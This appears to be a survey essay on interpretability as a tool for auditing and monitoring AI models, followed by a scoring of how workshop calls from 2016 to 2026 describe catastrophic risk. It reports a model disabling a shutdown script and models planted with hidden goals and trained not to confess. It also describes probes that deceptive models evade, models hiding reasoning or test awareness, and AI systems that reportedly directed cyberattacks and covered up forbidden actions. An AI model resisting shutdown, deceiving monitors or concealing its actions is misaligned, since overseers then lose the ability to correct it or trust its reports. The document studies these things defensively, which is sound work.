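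The researchers could also have asked the model about its aims. Amodei compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists, since the guilty and the innocent will both say no. Activations offer evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account, which is the main reason interpretability appeals to people who worry about deception. But researchers can misread that evidence, and a model could in principle learn to keep the telltale pattern out of its activations.

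Amodei added that the debate about these dangers was stuck because models were opaque. Nobody could catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought, so people had only theoretical arguments, which some found compelling and others laughable. He also gave reasons that workshop organizers had used years earlier, including laws that require lenders to explain mortgage decisions and the hope of learning biology from models. His company also had a commercial interest, since it planned to use interpretability to win customers in industries that value explanations.

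### Auditing, monitoring and investigation

An auditor examines a model before its release, so they can use slow methods. In the long run, Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would very probably find many problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would retrain the model and scan it again, much as a doctor repeats an MRI to see whether a treatment is working. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

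Monitoring happens while people are using the model, so it has to be cheap. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said in a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that a monitor which doubled the cost of running Gemini would double the budget Google needed for it. He also argued that interpretability helps more with testing, monitoring and analyzing incidents than with making a model safe in the first place.

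Researchers who study how misalignment arises often start from an incident. A model that puts a security hole in important monitoring code may be sabotaging its overseers or may be confused, and developers should respond very differently in each case. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that nobody would respond properly to such an incident without a rigorous account of what happened and why.

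An investigator doesn't always need the model's internals for this. Nanda's team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in a setting where it solved math problems and would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time. The behavior that had looked like a drive for self-preservation probably came from a badly written task.

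*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) includes monitoring and auditing among the field's unfinished work. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the safety organization Apollo Research and more than ten other institutions wrote the paper, so this was close to a consensus view within the field.

### The search for a planted objective

To test an audit, researchers need a model whose hidden properties they already know. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Some teams could use a sparse autoencoder, then the field's most popular tool.

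A sparse autoencoder deals with the problem that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. It rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Each direction *d*ᵢ is called a feature, *f*ᵢ(*x*) measures how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps the error small and nearly all the *f*ᵢ at zero. If this works, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as hedging or sad music. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

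Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most teams in the auditing game eventually found the goal, and that a team with the sparse autoencoder won. One member of that team, in New York, finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work, so the colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well. The game showed that an audit of this kind can succeed. But it is weak evidence that the sparse autoencoder was why the team won, because there were so few teams and one player was very fast. Amodei wrote only that some of the successful teams had used interpretability productively.

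*AuditBench*, the set of 56 models with planted behaviors, allowed a larger comparison. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that were given behaviors such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty and then trained not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

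With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write many openings for texts, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chat assistant. Tools that read or change internals helped mainly with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and steering the model toward honesty reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

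Part of the problem was the agent, which sometimes ignored a tool that produced good clues, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. People had similar trouble with pixel maps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than natural ones, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary a lot with the training used to implant them.

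Newer tools may do better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions outperformed the alternatives, sometimes without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

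The method rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, so a fluent description could still be false. The blogger Yogesh warns in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that a system which puts activations into words can hallucinate the thoughts that people want to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. An auditor who relies on the descriptions would have to do the same, which makes them less convenient.

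### Probes as lie detectors

For monitoring, researchers have mostly turned to linear probes, which are much simpler. A probe is the same kind of tool as the diagnostic classifier that language researchers used to find singular and plural subjects. It computes a score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

from an activation *h*, with weights *w* and a constant *b* learned from labeled examples, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. This costs almost nothing compared with running the model.

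In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on the contrast between instructions to be honest and instructions to deceive, then tested the probes on strategic deception that wasn't in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probes' AUC, the measure Caruana and colleagues used for the pneumonia models, as 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing.

Probes also seem to work better on more capable models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to distinguish deceptive arguments for wrong answers from honest arguments. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were right 70% to 80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% of the time on versions trained to reason at length. This is encouraging for monitoring stronger systems. But the researchers also found between 20 and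 nearly 100 separate directions, depending on the model, that carried information about deception, so a probe that follows one direction may miss deception that shows up along another.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, because it averages over all possible thresholds, and a monitor has to use one that rarely flags honest behavior. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If a company's agents take a million neutral turns a day, the looser threshold would produce about 20,000 false alarms a day and still miss more than two in five of the runs with falsification.

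The probes used GLM's activations, so they measured how well GLM could detect falsification in Gemini's transcript. Such probes could make a practical monitor, but they don't directly test the safety argument, because the evidence comes from what Gemini wrote and did rather than from its internals.

A harder case is a model that has learned to deceive because its training rewarded deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites tests by Taufeeque and colleagues on four models after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Outside the original domain, the probes' average AUC fell to 0.376, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, although nobody had trained the models to fool the probes. The results varied widely.

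A probe that had lost all its information would score about 0.5, so one that scores much lower must be picking up real information and reading it backwards. This can happen when every training example shows a model answering truthfully. The probe then can't separate "this answer is true" from "this is the answer the model will give", because the two differ only when the model lies. In the experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on truthful contexts scored near zero at the network's final layer, while probes trained on a mix of truthful and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 at the same layer. The model still represented the truth there, but the first set of probes had learned to track the answer it would give.

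To fix a probe in this way, developers need examples in which they know the model is lying. They have these when the deception was planted, but may not have them for a new model. Nanda raised this problem with 80,000 Hours. A model that gives a false answer may be lying, but may also be mistaken or blindly following a rule of thumb, and researchers have no independent record of what it believed. Nanda also discussed a probe that detected harmful requests 99.9% of the time, even when users had disguised them with tricks that got the model to comply. He thought this figure would impress people more than it should. The probe detected whether the request was harmful, not what the model intended, and people had not yet had much chance to try to evade it.

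### The critics

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticized the safety case for interpretability in a 2023 LessWrong essay, "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". He argued that audits for deception were out of reach and that too many people new to AI safety were choosing this field over more promising ones. The Sonnet 4.5 audit counts against the broadest form of this criticism, because a simple edit to the model's activations made a test usable again. It doesn't refute Segerie's claim about deception, since the researchers restored an ordinary test and didn't read the model's aims from its activations.

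Nanda himself published an article in 2025 titled "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI". He argues that even if researchers understood 90% of what a model computes, which is more than he expects, the deception could be in the other 10%. He no longer believes interpretability can guarantee a model's honesty, but he doesn't think any other method can either, and he would gladly accept a tool that finds deception with medium reliability.

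He also warned that researchers in this field easily fool themselves. David Bau's group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, so the researchers seemed to have changed the fact stored in the model. Later work showed that if a user said "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The edit had apparently added a much stronger association with Rome, which overrode the old fact without erasing it. A developer who tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a model could make the same mistake and leave the knowledge recoverable.

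The most damaging evidence came from inside the field. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first they measured progress by how accurately the features reconstructed an activation for a given number of active features. The team acknowledged that six months of this taught them little about whether the tool was useful, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more by testing it on specific tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. They also got poor results when they used sparse autoencoders to try to make a model forget something.

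Sparse autoencoders did help researchers notice things they weren't looking for. For example, they revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Nanda concluded that they are good at suggesting hypotheses, but that simple probes and steering vectors work better once researchers know which concept they want to detect or change. The Sonnet 4.5 audit fits this pattern, since a steering vector from one pair of prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders. Nanda's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but didn't call them useless.

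### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had replaced its main aim, complete reverse engineering, with solving specific problems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team recommended that researchers start with a goal for future systems, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and then choose a task on today's models that measures progress toward it. They should try the simplest methods first and stop if reading a model's written reasoning solves the problem, as it did with the shutdown script.

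The team gave disappointment as one reason, since years of ambitious work had left much of each activation unexplained, with no sign that the error would go away. Opportunity was another, since models had begun to show behavior, such as test awareness, that researchers could previously only speculate about. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, in case AGI arrived soon. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) makes a related complaint that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action", and proposes systems that would let doctors or other experts question a model and order corrections.

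A measurable task can mislead researchers too. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly think "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss more careful deception. Yogesh develops this objection and argues that researchers must choose between understanding the machine and improving a metric. That choice is too stark, because a team can hardly find a hidden goal without understanding something about the model. But the objection applies to tasks that a crude correlation can solve.

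Other critics thought the team had the wrong idea of how science advances. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone uses within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. A long-standing skeptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for publicly changing course but considered the outcome entirely foreseeable. The team accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagreed about how much. They argued only that curiosity already draws more researchers to such work than its results justify.

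### The case for full reverse engineering

Many researchers have kept the older aim. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research in 2025, estimates their number at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff, including Chris Olah, Lee Sharkey and David Bau. The full survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), estimates only 30 to 60 for pragmatic work. Sharkey is on both lists, so the two groups overlap.

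Their best argument is that a probe can only answer the question someone trained it to answer. Nanda's early research shows what it might miss. He took apart a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. He found that it used trigonometry. A network can represent each number as an angle and combine two of them with the identity

cos(*θ*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*θa*) cos(*θb*) − sin(*θa*) sin(*θb*)

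where *θ* is chosen so that a full turn of the circle corresponds to once around the clock. Nanda had no idea this algorithm was there until he examined the weights, so he could not have trained a probe to look for it. If a future model deceives people by some equally unexpected route, a complete account of its workings would reveal it, and a collection of probes might not.

But this network did one simple calculation. A language model that answers an easy question about a basketball player does many things at once. It looks up the fact but also responds to the player's surname and to how common each sport is. When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda what had changed since his early work, he said he no longer saw a realistic path to the kind of guarantee some people want. Amodei was more hopeful in April 2025. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose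 even very advanced AI within five to ten years, though he worried that powerful AI might come first.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

By the end of 2026, Amodei's own interpretability team had moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the previous year, it had shifted toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and how training shapes their behavior.

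Lindsey's reasons differ somewhat from the DeepMind team's because the need had become more urgent. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody yet had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. Later, Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Developers had to explain these incidents, and the explanation often depended on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

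Developers are also becoming less able to rely on what models write. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on tests of unreleased models and reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If this continues, whoever investigates the next shutdown incident may find nothing useful in the model's written reasoning and have to examine its activations, with tools that still miss many of the deceptions researchers already know about.

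## When catastrophic-risk language first appeared, and how explicit it became

AI developers and AISI now write openly about models that hide their reasoning or cover up what they have done. Workshop organizers were slower to mention such dangers in their calls, and safety workshop organizers were more explicit than interpretability workshop organizers. In 2022, organizers of a NeurIPS safety workshop named existential risk, the threat of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's future. In 2025, organizers of an interpretability workshop cited deceptive behavior as a reason for their work. No interpretability workshop is known to have mentioned a societal catastrophe in its call.

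These dates depend on how one reads a few short phrases, and on whether each phrase gives a reason for the research or only a topic for papers. Topics don't count toward a call's score on the explicitness scale.

### Reliable and aligned systems, 2016 and 2017

The series Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild began at ICML in 2016. In Jacob Steinhardt's email call of April 5, the organizers asked how to be confident that a system will keep performing well when its inputs are new or chosen by an attacker. Their examples were autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants, and they were particularly interested in situations "where the cost of failure is high", which puts the call at level 1. They also wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", but that phrase describes a hoped-for benefit without mentioning a danger, so it doesn't raise the score.

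The word "interpretability" doesn't appear in the call. The organizers came closest when they asked how people can monitor large systems well enough to "judge for themselves" whether they still work, and how to give people tools for stepping in. Interpretability might help with that, but so might simpler tools, such as a chart of daily error rates. According to ICML's list of workshops, the event took place in a Marriott hotel on the same day as the first WHI workshop, which met at Microsoft, so a researcher interested in both subjects had to choose.

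The second edition was at NIPS in December 2016. In the September call, which Steinhardt also sent out, the organizers asked how to deploy autonomous systems safely when human monitoring becomes "difficult or infeasible". They wanted assurances of reliability "especially as systems scale in autonomy and complexity". The problem they described grows as systems develop, so the call reaches level 2, but only just. The organizers still illustrated the stakes with cars and surgical assistants, and monitoring can become infeasible just because there are too many systems to watch, as it would for a company with ten thousand simple delivery robots.

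One of the five themes in the September call was value learning, or how a system can learn what its users want. *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the abstract in the NIPS program, left this theme out but kept the sentence about infeasible monitoring. It described monitoring as "allowing humans to meaningfully track the state of the system", which again could include interpretability but doesn't require it.

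The September call contains the phrase "existential risk" only in the name of a sponsor, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Counting that mention would date catastrophic-risk language six years too early. In its note on the event, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, CSER described the workshop's 29 papers as work in AI safety, a term the organizers hadn't used in the call.

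The third edition, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* at ICML in August 2017, used milder language. Its abstract kept the self-driving cars and surgical assistants but dropped the references to the long run and to growing autonomy. Monitoring was no longer a main theme and appeared only in a remark about human factors. The abstract scores 1.

Steinhardt then helped organize a NIPS workshop on alignment, held on December 9, 2017. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues argued that misaligned incentives are a common problem among humans, as when a salesperson on commission sells customers things they don't need, so "we should expect similar challenges" with artificial agents. Researchers had already seen systems "hack" their reward functions, collecting the reward without doing what their designers wanted. The organizers considered it crucial to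 find trustworthy answers "as AI capabilities develop".

This is a clear level 2, because the danger comes from a system pursuing the wrong goal and matters more as the system becomes more capable. Interpretability has only a small part in the abstract, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed "transparency to human inspection" as one of three example methods for building reliable systems. The other two were adversarial training and learning in which a system recognizes what it doesn't know. They didn't describe a harm that transparency would prevent, so this passage scores 0.

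### The 2019 workshop on safe machine learning

*Safe Machine Learning*, an ICLR workshop held in New Orleans on May 6, 2019, was more direct about the future. Its abstract says that current algorithms tend to be "brittle and opaque", pick up bias from their data, and often pursue objectives that don't match what people want. It predicts that many of these problems will "get worse as our systems become more advanced", since a more capable system could find cleverer ways to satisfy a badly written objective. The abstract as a whole scores 2. It is a stronger case than the 2016 call because it treats the systems' abilities as a source of danger, regardless of how many systems are in use.

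The organizers listed eleven research problems under three headings: specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring, understanding and controlling it). They put interpretability under assurance. They asked how developers can "robustly determine whether a system is working as intended" before deploying it widely, even if nobody has formally specified what it should do. The lack of a formal specification was also the problem with the software analogy in the call for the debugging workshop, which met on the same day.

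The passage scores 0 because its question about interpretability mentions no harm. There is a case for level 2, because the organizers included "opaque" in a list of problems and expected many of them to get worse. But they didn't say that opacity was one of these, or what damage it would do. The safety organizers described a greater danger than the debugging workshop's organizers did, but didn't explain how interpretability would reduce it. The debugging organizers named smaller dangers, such as biased parole decisions, but presented interpretability as a way to catch them, so their call scored 1 on both measures.

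The word "catastrophically" occurs twice in the abstract, both times under robustness. The organizers asked whether developers can ensure that a trained system "never fails catastrophically", and design reinforcement learning algorithms that avoid such failures even during training. They meant extremely poor performance in the worst case. One example would be a robot that falls down the stairs while learning to walk.

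The problem of interruptibility, also under assurance, is a better candidate for explicit language. The organizers warned that an agent "may learn to avoid interruptions by the human supervisor" if interruptions reduce its reward. For example, a cleaning robot that gets no reward while switched off might learn to stay away from the person who switches it off. It would be resisting oversight, which is level 3, without needing to deceive anyone or want to survive.

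Interruptibility is a topic, so it leaves the score at 2. One could object that this is too strict, since the organizers explained what could go wrong and presumably listed the problem because they thought it mattered. If so, the whole abstract should score 3. The passage on interpretability would still score 0, because the organizers treated interpretability and interruptibility as separate problems and didn't suggest that looking inside an agent would reveal a plan to avoid being switched off.

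One of the workshop's stated aims was to "bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety". Near-term safety concerns the faults of present systems, such as discrimination and vulnerability to attack. Long-term safety concerns more capable future systems, especially whether they will share human values. Krakovna (2019), one of the organizers, reports in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that about 100 people attended. Of the 35 accepted papers, 5 were about long-term safety and 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Another 5 were about interpretability, which Krakovna counted as near-term work.

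The long-term papers were less alarming than the label suggests. One, by David Krueger and colleagues, showed that an agent can have a hidden incentive to change its circumstances instead of solving its task. Krakovna's example is a household robot that must predict whether its owner will want coffee, and makes the job easier by waking the owner early. In another, Zachary Kenton and colleagues trained a "catastrophe classifier" to block dangerous actions in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves around a board. The catastrophes in that paper were only simulated, which is another reason not to date risk language by searching for the word.

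Participants did connect interpretability with long-term safety during the workshop. The main conclusion of the panel on overlaps between research areas was that progress in interpretability is "useful for all safety problems". Cynthia Rudin, who also spoke at the debugging workshop that day, argued in her talk that it helps with research problems in every area of safety. But one panelist cautioned that a solution to a near-term problem may not be general enough for a similar long-term one. For instance, being able to read a parole model doesn't guarantee that anyone could read the goals of an advanced agent. The panel reached its conclusion after the call was written, so it can't raise the call's score.

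### Existential risk at NeurIPS in 2022

*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) is the first announcement in this record to name existential risk as a concern. It describes the workshop as the first at a top machine learning conference, to the organizers' knowledge, "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks" (existential risks). The earlier calls support this. Several, beginning in 2016, discuss dangers from more advanced systems, but none of those mentions extinction or anything comparable.

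They also offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. To qualify for the second half, an analysis had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies for reducing them. The ML Safety Newsletter described this half as prizes for papers that discuss reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI". Here "catastrophic" does mean harm on a very large scale, so the 2022 wording is clearly level 4.

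Both texts are announcements, and the organizers' post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many readers already took existential risk seriously. The formal call may have had a different tone. But a prize for analyzing existential risk works only if submitters know about it, so the organizers must have intended to raise the subject openly.

The passage on interpretability is less explicit about catastrophic risk than the announcement as a whole. The organizers divided safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which includes using AI to defend against cyberattacks. They put interpretability under monitoring, which is meant to detect undesirable behavior and unexpected functions. They wrote that interpretability "could be useful for understanding the goals/thought processes of advanced AI systems".

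This passage fits level 2 because it is about undesirable behavior and the goals of advanced systems. It would have reached level 4 if the organizers had written that understanding those goals could prevent a catastrophe. Some people might still score it at 4, because most readers of the announcement could infer that step and the organizers linked to a separate post on how the four areas bear on existential risk. Even at level 2, the passage marks an important date, because no earlier passage on interpretability in the scorable calls from these conferences clearly rises above level 1.

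Deception is harder to find in the 2022 texts. The topics under alignment included designing agents to be corrigible (willing to accept correction) and stopping them from pursuing unintended subgoals. Under monitoring, the organizers listed research on Trojans, hidden functions that make a network suddenly change its behavior under certain conditions. The newsletter also promoted a NeurIPS competition on detecting Trojans and included a question about how hard it is to find "hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden". This resembles the worry that a model might behave well only during tests, but an attacker plants a Trojan on purpose, while the worry about deceptive AI is that a model could learn to deceive without anyone intending it. All of these were topics or part of a separate competition, and none was a stated reason for the workshop.

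Other organizers in 2022 were more restrained. The call for *AISafety 2022*, a safety workshop at the broader AI conference IJCAI-ECAI, said safety was becoming more relevant "as humans are progressively ruled out" of the control loop. This is a concern about growing autonomy, which is level 2. Safety researchers as a group had evidently not adopted the language of extinction, even though some of them offered prizes for it that year.

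### Interpretability workshops before 2024

The calls for the first interpretability workshops contained no catastrophic-risk language. The call for the NIPS symposium on interpretable machine learning, held on December 7, 2017, is the easiest to mistake for an exception because it mentions safety in three places. Its organizers listed "safe AI" among the symposium's topics and among the research areas that interpretability might affect. They also argued that to make the AI in self-driving cars safe, developers will need ways of understanding its "rare but costly mistakes", and that straightforward black-box models won't be enough.

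This puts the symposium at level 1, both as a whole and in its case for interpretability. The call for the 2016 workshop, by some of the same people, scored 0, so they added a harm when they reused the text about crime prediction. That harm is a car crash, which should become less common, if anything, as cars become more advanced. Two days later, at the same conference, Hadfield-Menell and his co-organizers warned about misaligned agents.

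The other interpretability calls from 2016 to 2019 also score no higher than level 1, and several score 0. The record from 2020 to 2023 is too sparse to show when the language changed. The WHI entry for 2020 and BlackboxNLP's rationales from these years mention no harm, but they represent only two workshop series. Rationales are missing for other interpretability workshops of the period, and any of them could have mentioned deception or advanced AI.

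The older argument was still in use in 2022, at the same NeurIPS conference as the ML Safety Workshop. In *Progress and Challenges in Building Trustworthy Embodied AI*, a related workshop on robots and self-driving cars, Tang, Leung and colleagues wrote that the opaque nature of deep learning keeps people "from readily trusting the autonomous agents", especially in safety-critical tasks. This is the 2017 WHI argument applied to robots instead of medical models, and it belongs at level 1.

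### Mechanistic interpretability, 2024 to 2026

The first mechanistic interpretability workshop met at ICML in July 2024. The organizers wrote on its site that people know "concerningly little" about how increasingly large and capable models do what they do (ICML, 2024). They added that this makes it difficult to rely on the models "in high-stakes situations", or to "reason about or address" cases where they show undesirable behavior.

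The call scores 1. The organizers wrote that models were becoming more capable and that understanding had not kept up, but they didn't write that greater capability made models more dangerous. "Undesirable behavior" could cover almost anything from a rude answer to sabotage, but the topic list makes the milder reading more likely. Its examples of real problems were hallucinations, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). The list doesn't include deception, although it is broad enough to include protein folding and the biology of vision.

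People who read only ICML's program entry would have seen no safety argument. The entry has a one-sentence definition of mechanistic interpretability and an invitation to visit the site, so by itself it would score 0.

The second workshop, at NeurIPS in December 2025, had a new rationale. The organizers wrote that people's understanding of networks lags far behind the networks' performance, which makes it hard to predict what a model will do, ensure that it is reliable, and notice "sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior". The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop therefore reaches level 3 on both scores. Its call is the earliest known interpretability call to give deception as a reason for the work.

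The change of verb matters as much as the word "deceptive". In 2024 the organizers wanted to address cases where models exhibit undesirable behavior, which assumes that somebody has noticed the behavior. In 2025 they wrote about detecting it, which suggests that it may be hidden. The possibility of hidden behavior is the main argument for looking inside a model that might act well only while people are watching.

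The reference to deception is still brief and rather vague. The organizers didn't say who might deceive whom or what would follow, and "adversarial" could refer to human attackers as well as to models. Deception comes last in a list of three things that people can't do well. The sentence before that list describes understanding networks as "a fundamental scientific challenge", and the sentence after it is about scientific mysteries. Most of the rationale would suit a BlackboxNLP call.

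The organizers' July 13 email announcing the call asked for work that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". They repeated this request almost word for word in their next email, on August 5 (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). Neither email mentions safety or deception, so researchers could have submitted papers without seeing either mentioned.

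The exact date of the new wording is slightly uncertain. The surviving copy of the 2025 site includes a request for feedback from attendees, so it dates from after the workshop on December 7. The organizers may have posted the sentence in July or added it later. It was in use by the following spring, because the site for the ICML 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had the same paragraph while the workshop was still accepting papers.

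That site also scores 3 on both measures, but because the organizers reused the text, it is not a second independent sign of rising concern. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote a much milder version for the conference program, saying that the current lack of understanding "causes significant issues for safety and scientific understanding". The abstract doesn't specify those issues, so on its own it would score no more than 1. In both 2024 and 2026, the text in ICML's program was less explicit than the text on the workshop's own site.

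### Other recent calls

Most of the other interpretability organizers in 2024 and 2025 didn't mention harm. *NeurIPS'24 Workshop: Interpretability in Action* (Yadav, 2024) aimed to connect classical interpretability research with methods for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its topics included mechanistic interpretability and the "ethical and legal needs" for requiring interpretable models. The organizers didn't cite any danger as a reason for the work, so the call scores 0.

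Another NeurIPS workshop that year covered interventions in foundation models, such as editing a model's activations. The surviving call lists topics but gives no rationale, so there is nothing to score.

In 2025 Tal Haklay and her co-organizers ran an ICML workshop on "actionable" interpretability. In their abstract in ICML's program, they complained that findings about models' inner workings "have rarely influenced real-world AI development". They wanted concrete improvements in "model alignment, robustness, and domain-specific performance". They therefore included alignment among the reasons for interpretability, but as a quality that developers can improve, like accuracy, and they didn't mention what a misaligned model might do. The workshop's call, ICML (2025), lists hallucinations, biases and attacks as problems to solve, and healthcare, finance and cybersecurity as high-stakes fields.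 These are topics, so both scores are 0.

Haklay's workshop and Google DeepMind's team, which announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability five months later, both wanted researchers to show that their findings were useful. DeepMind's team chose its problems with AGI in mind, whereas a paper on improving a medical chatbot would have fit the workshop's call for papers. The workshop also invited papers questioning whether interpretability should aim to be actionable at all.

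The program abstract for NeurIPS's *CogInterp* describes models as "achieving or even exceeding human performance in a wide range of domains". A safety call might have used this to introduce a warning, but the abstract uses it to introduce an interest in how models perform those tasks, with methods drawn from cognitive science. The abstract confirms the workshop's score of 0.

Safety workshops in 2025 varied too. The organizers of an ICML workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models wrote of concerns that arise as these models' intelligence "approaches or surpasses that of humans", and of an "urgent need" to align them with human values. That language is at least level 2. The summary of a workshop on trustworthy foundation models in NeurIPS's Mexico City program lists discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations and environmental concerns. It scores 1 because these harms,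 though serious for society, come from present systems, and the organizers didn't describe them as irreversible or catastrophic. In the same program, the organizers of a workshop on knowledge graphs cited the problem of "catastrophic forgetting", which happens when a network loses old skills while learning new ones.

### The calls in order

The table gives a short quotation from each main call, along with the call's two scores. "None" means that the organizers did not mention interpretability or transparency.

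| Date | Workshop | Type | Telling phrase | Whole call | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | Safety | "beneficial in the long run" | 1 | None |
| December 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS | Safety | "as systems scale in autonomy and complexity" | 2 (borderline) | None |
| August 2017 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | Safety | "high stakes applications" | 1 | None |
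| December 7, 2017 | Interpretable Machine Learning, NIPS | Interpretability | "rare but costly mistakes" | 1 | 1 |
| December 9, 2017 | Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS | Safety | "misaligned incentives" | 2 | 0 |
| May 2019 | Safe Machine Learning, ICLR | Safety | "get worse as our systems become more advanced" | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | ML Safety Workshop, NeurIPS (announcement) | Safety | "explicitly discuss x-risks" | 4 | 2 |
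| July 2024 | Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML | Interpretability | "undesirable behavior" | 1 | 1 |
| December 2024 | Interpretable AI, NeurIPS | Interpretability | "ethical and legal needs" | 0 | 0 |
| July 2025 | Actionable Interpretability, ICML | Interpretability | "model alignment, robustness" | 0 | 0 |
| December 2025 | CogInterp, NeurIPS | Interpretability | "exceeding human performance" | 0 | 0 |
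| December 2025 | Mechanistic Interpretability, NeurIPS | Interpretability | "adversarial or deceptive behavior" | 3 | 3 |
| July 2026 | Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML | Interpretability | Same as 2025 | 3 | 3 |

### Which year counts as the first

The first risk language in these calls could be dated to 2016 if any concern about increasingly autonomous systems counts, but only to 2025 if an interpretability workshop has to mention deception.

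| Test | Earliest safety workshop found | Earliest interpretability workshop found |
|---|---|---|
| The word "catastrophic" or "catastrophically" in any sense | 2019 | None |
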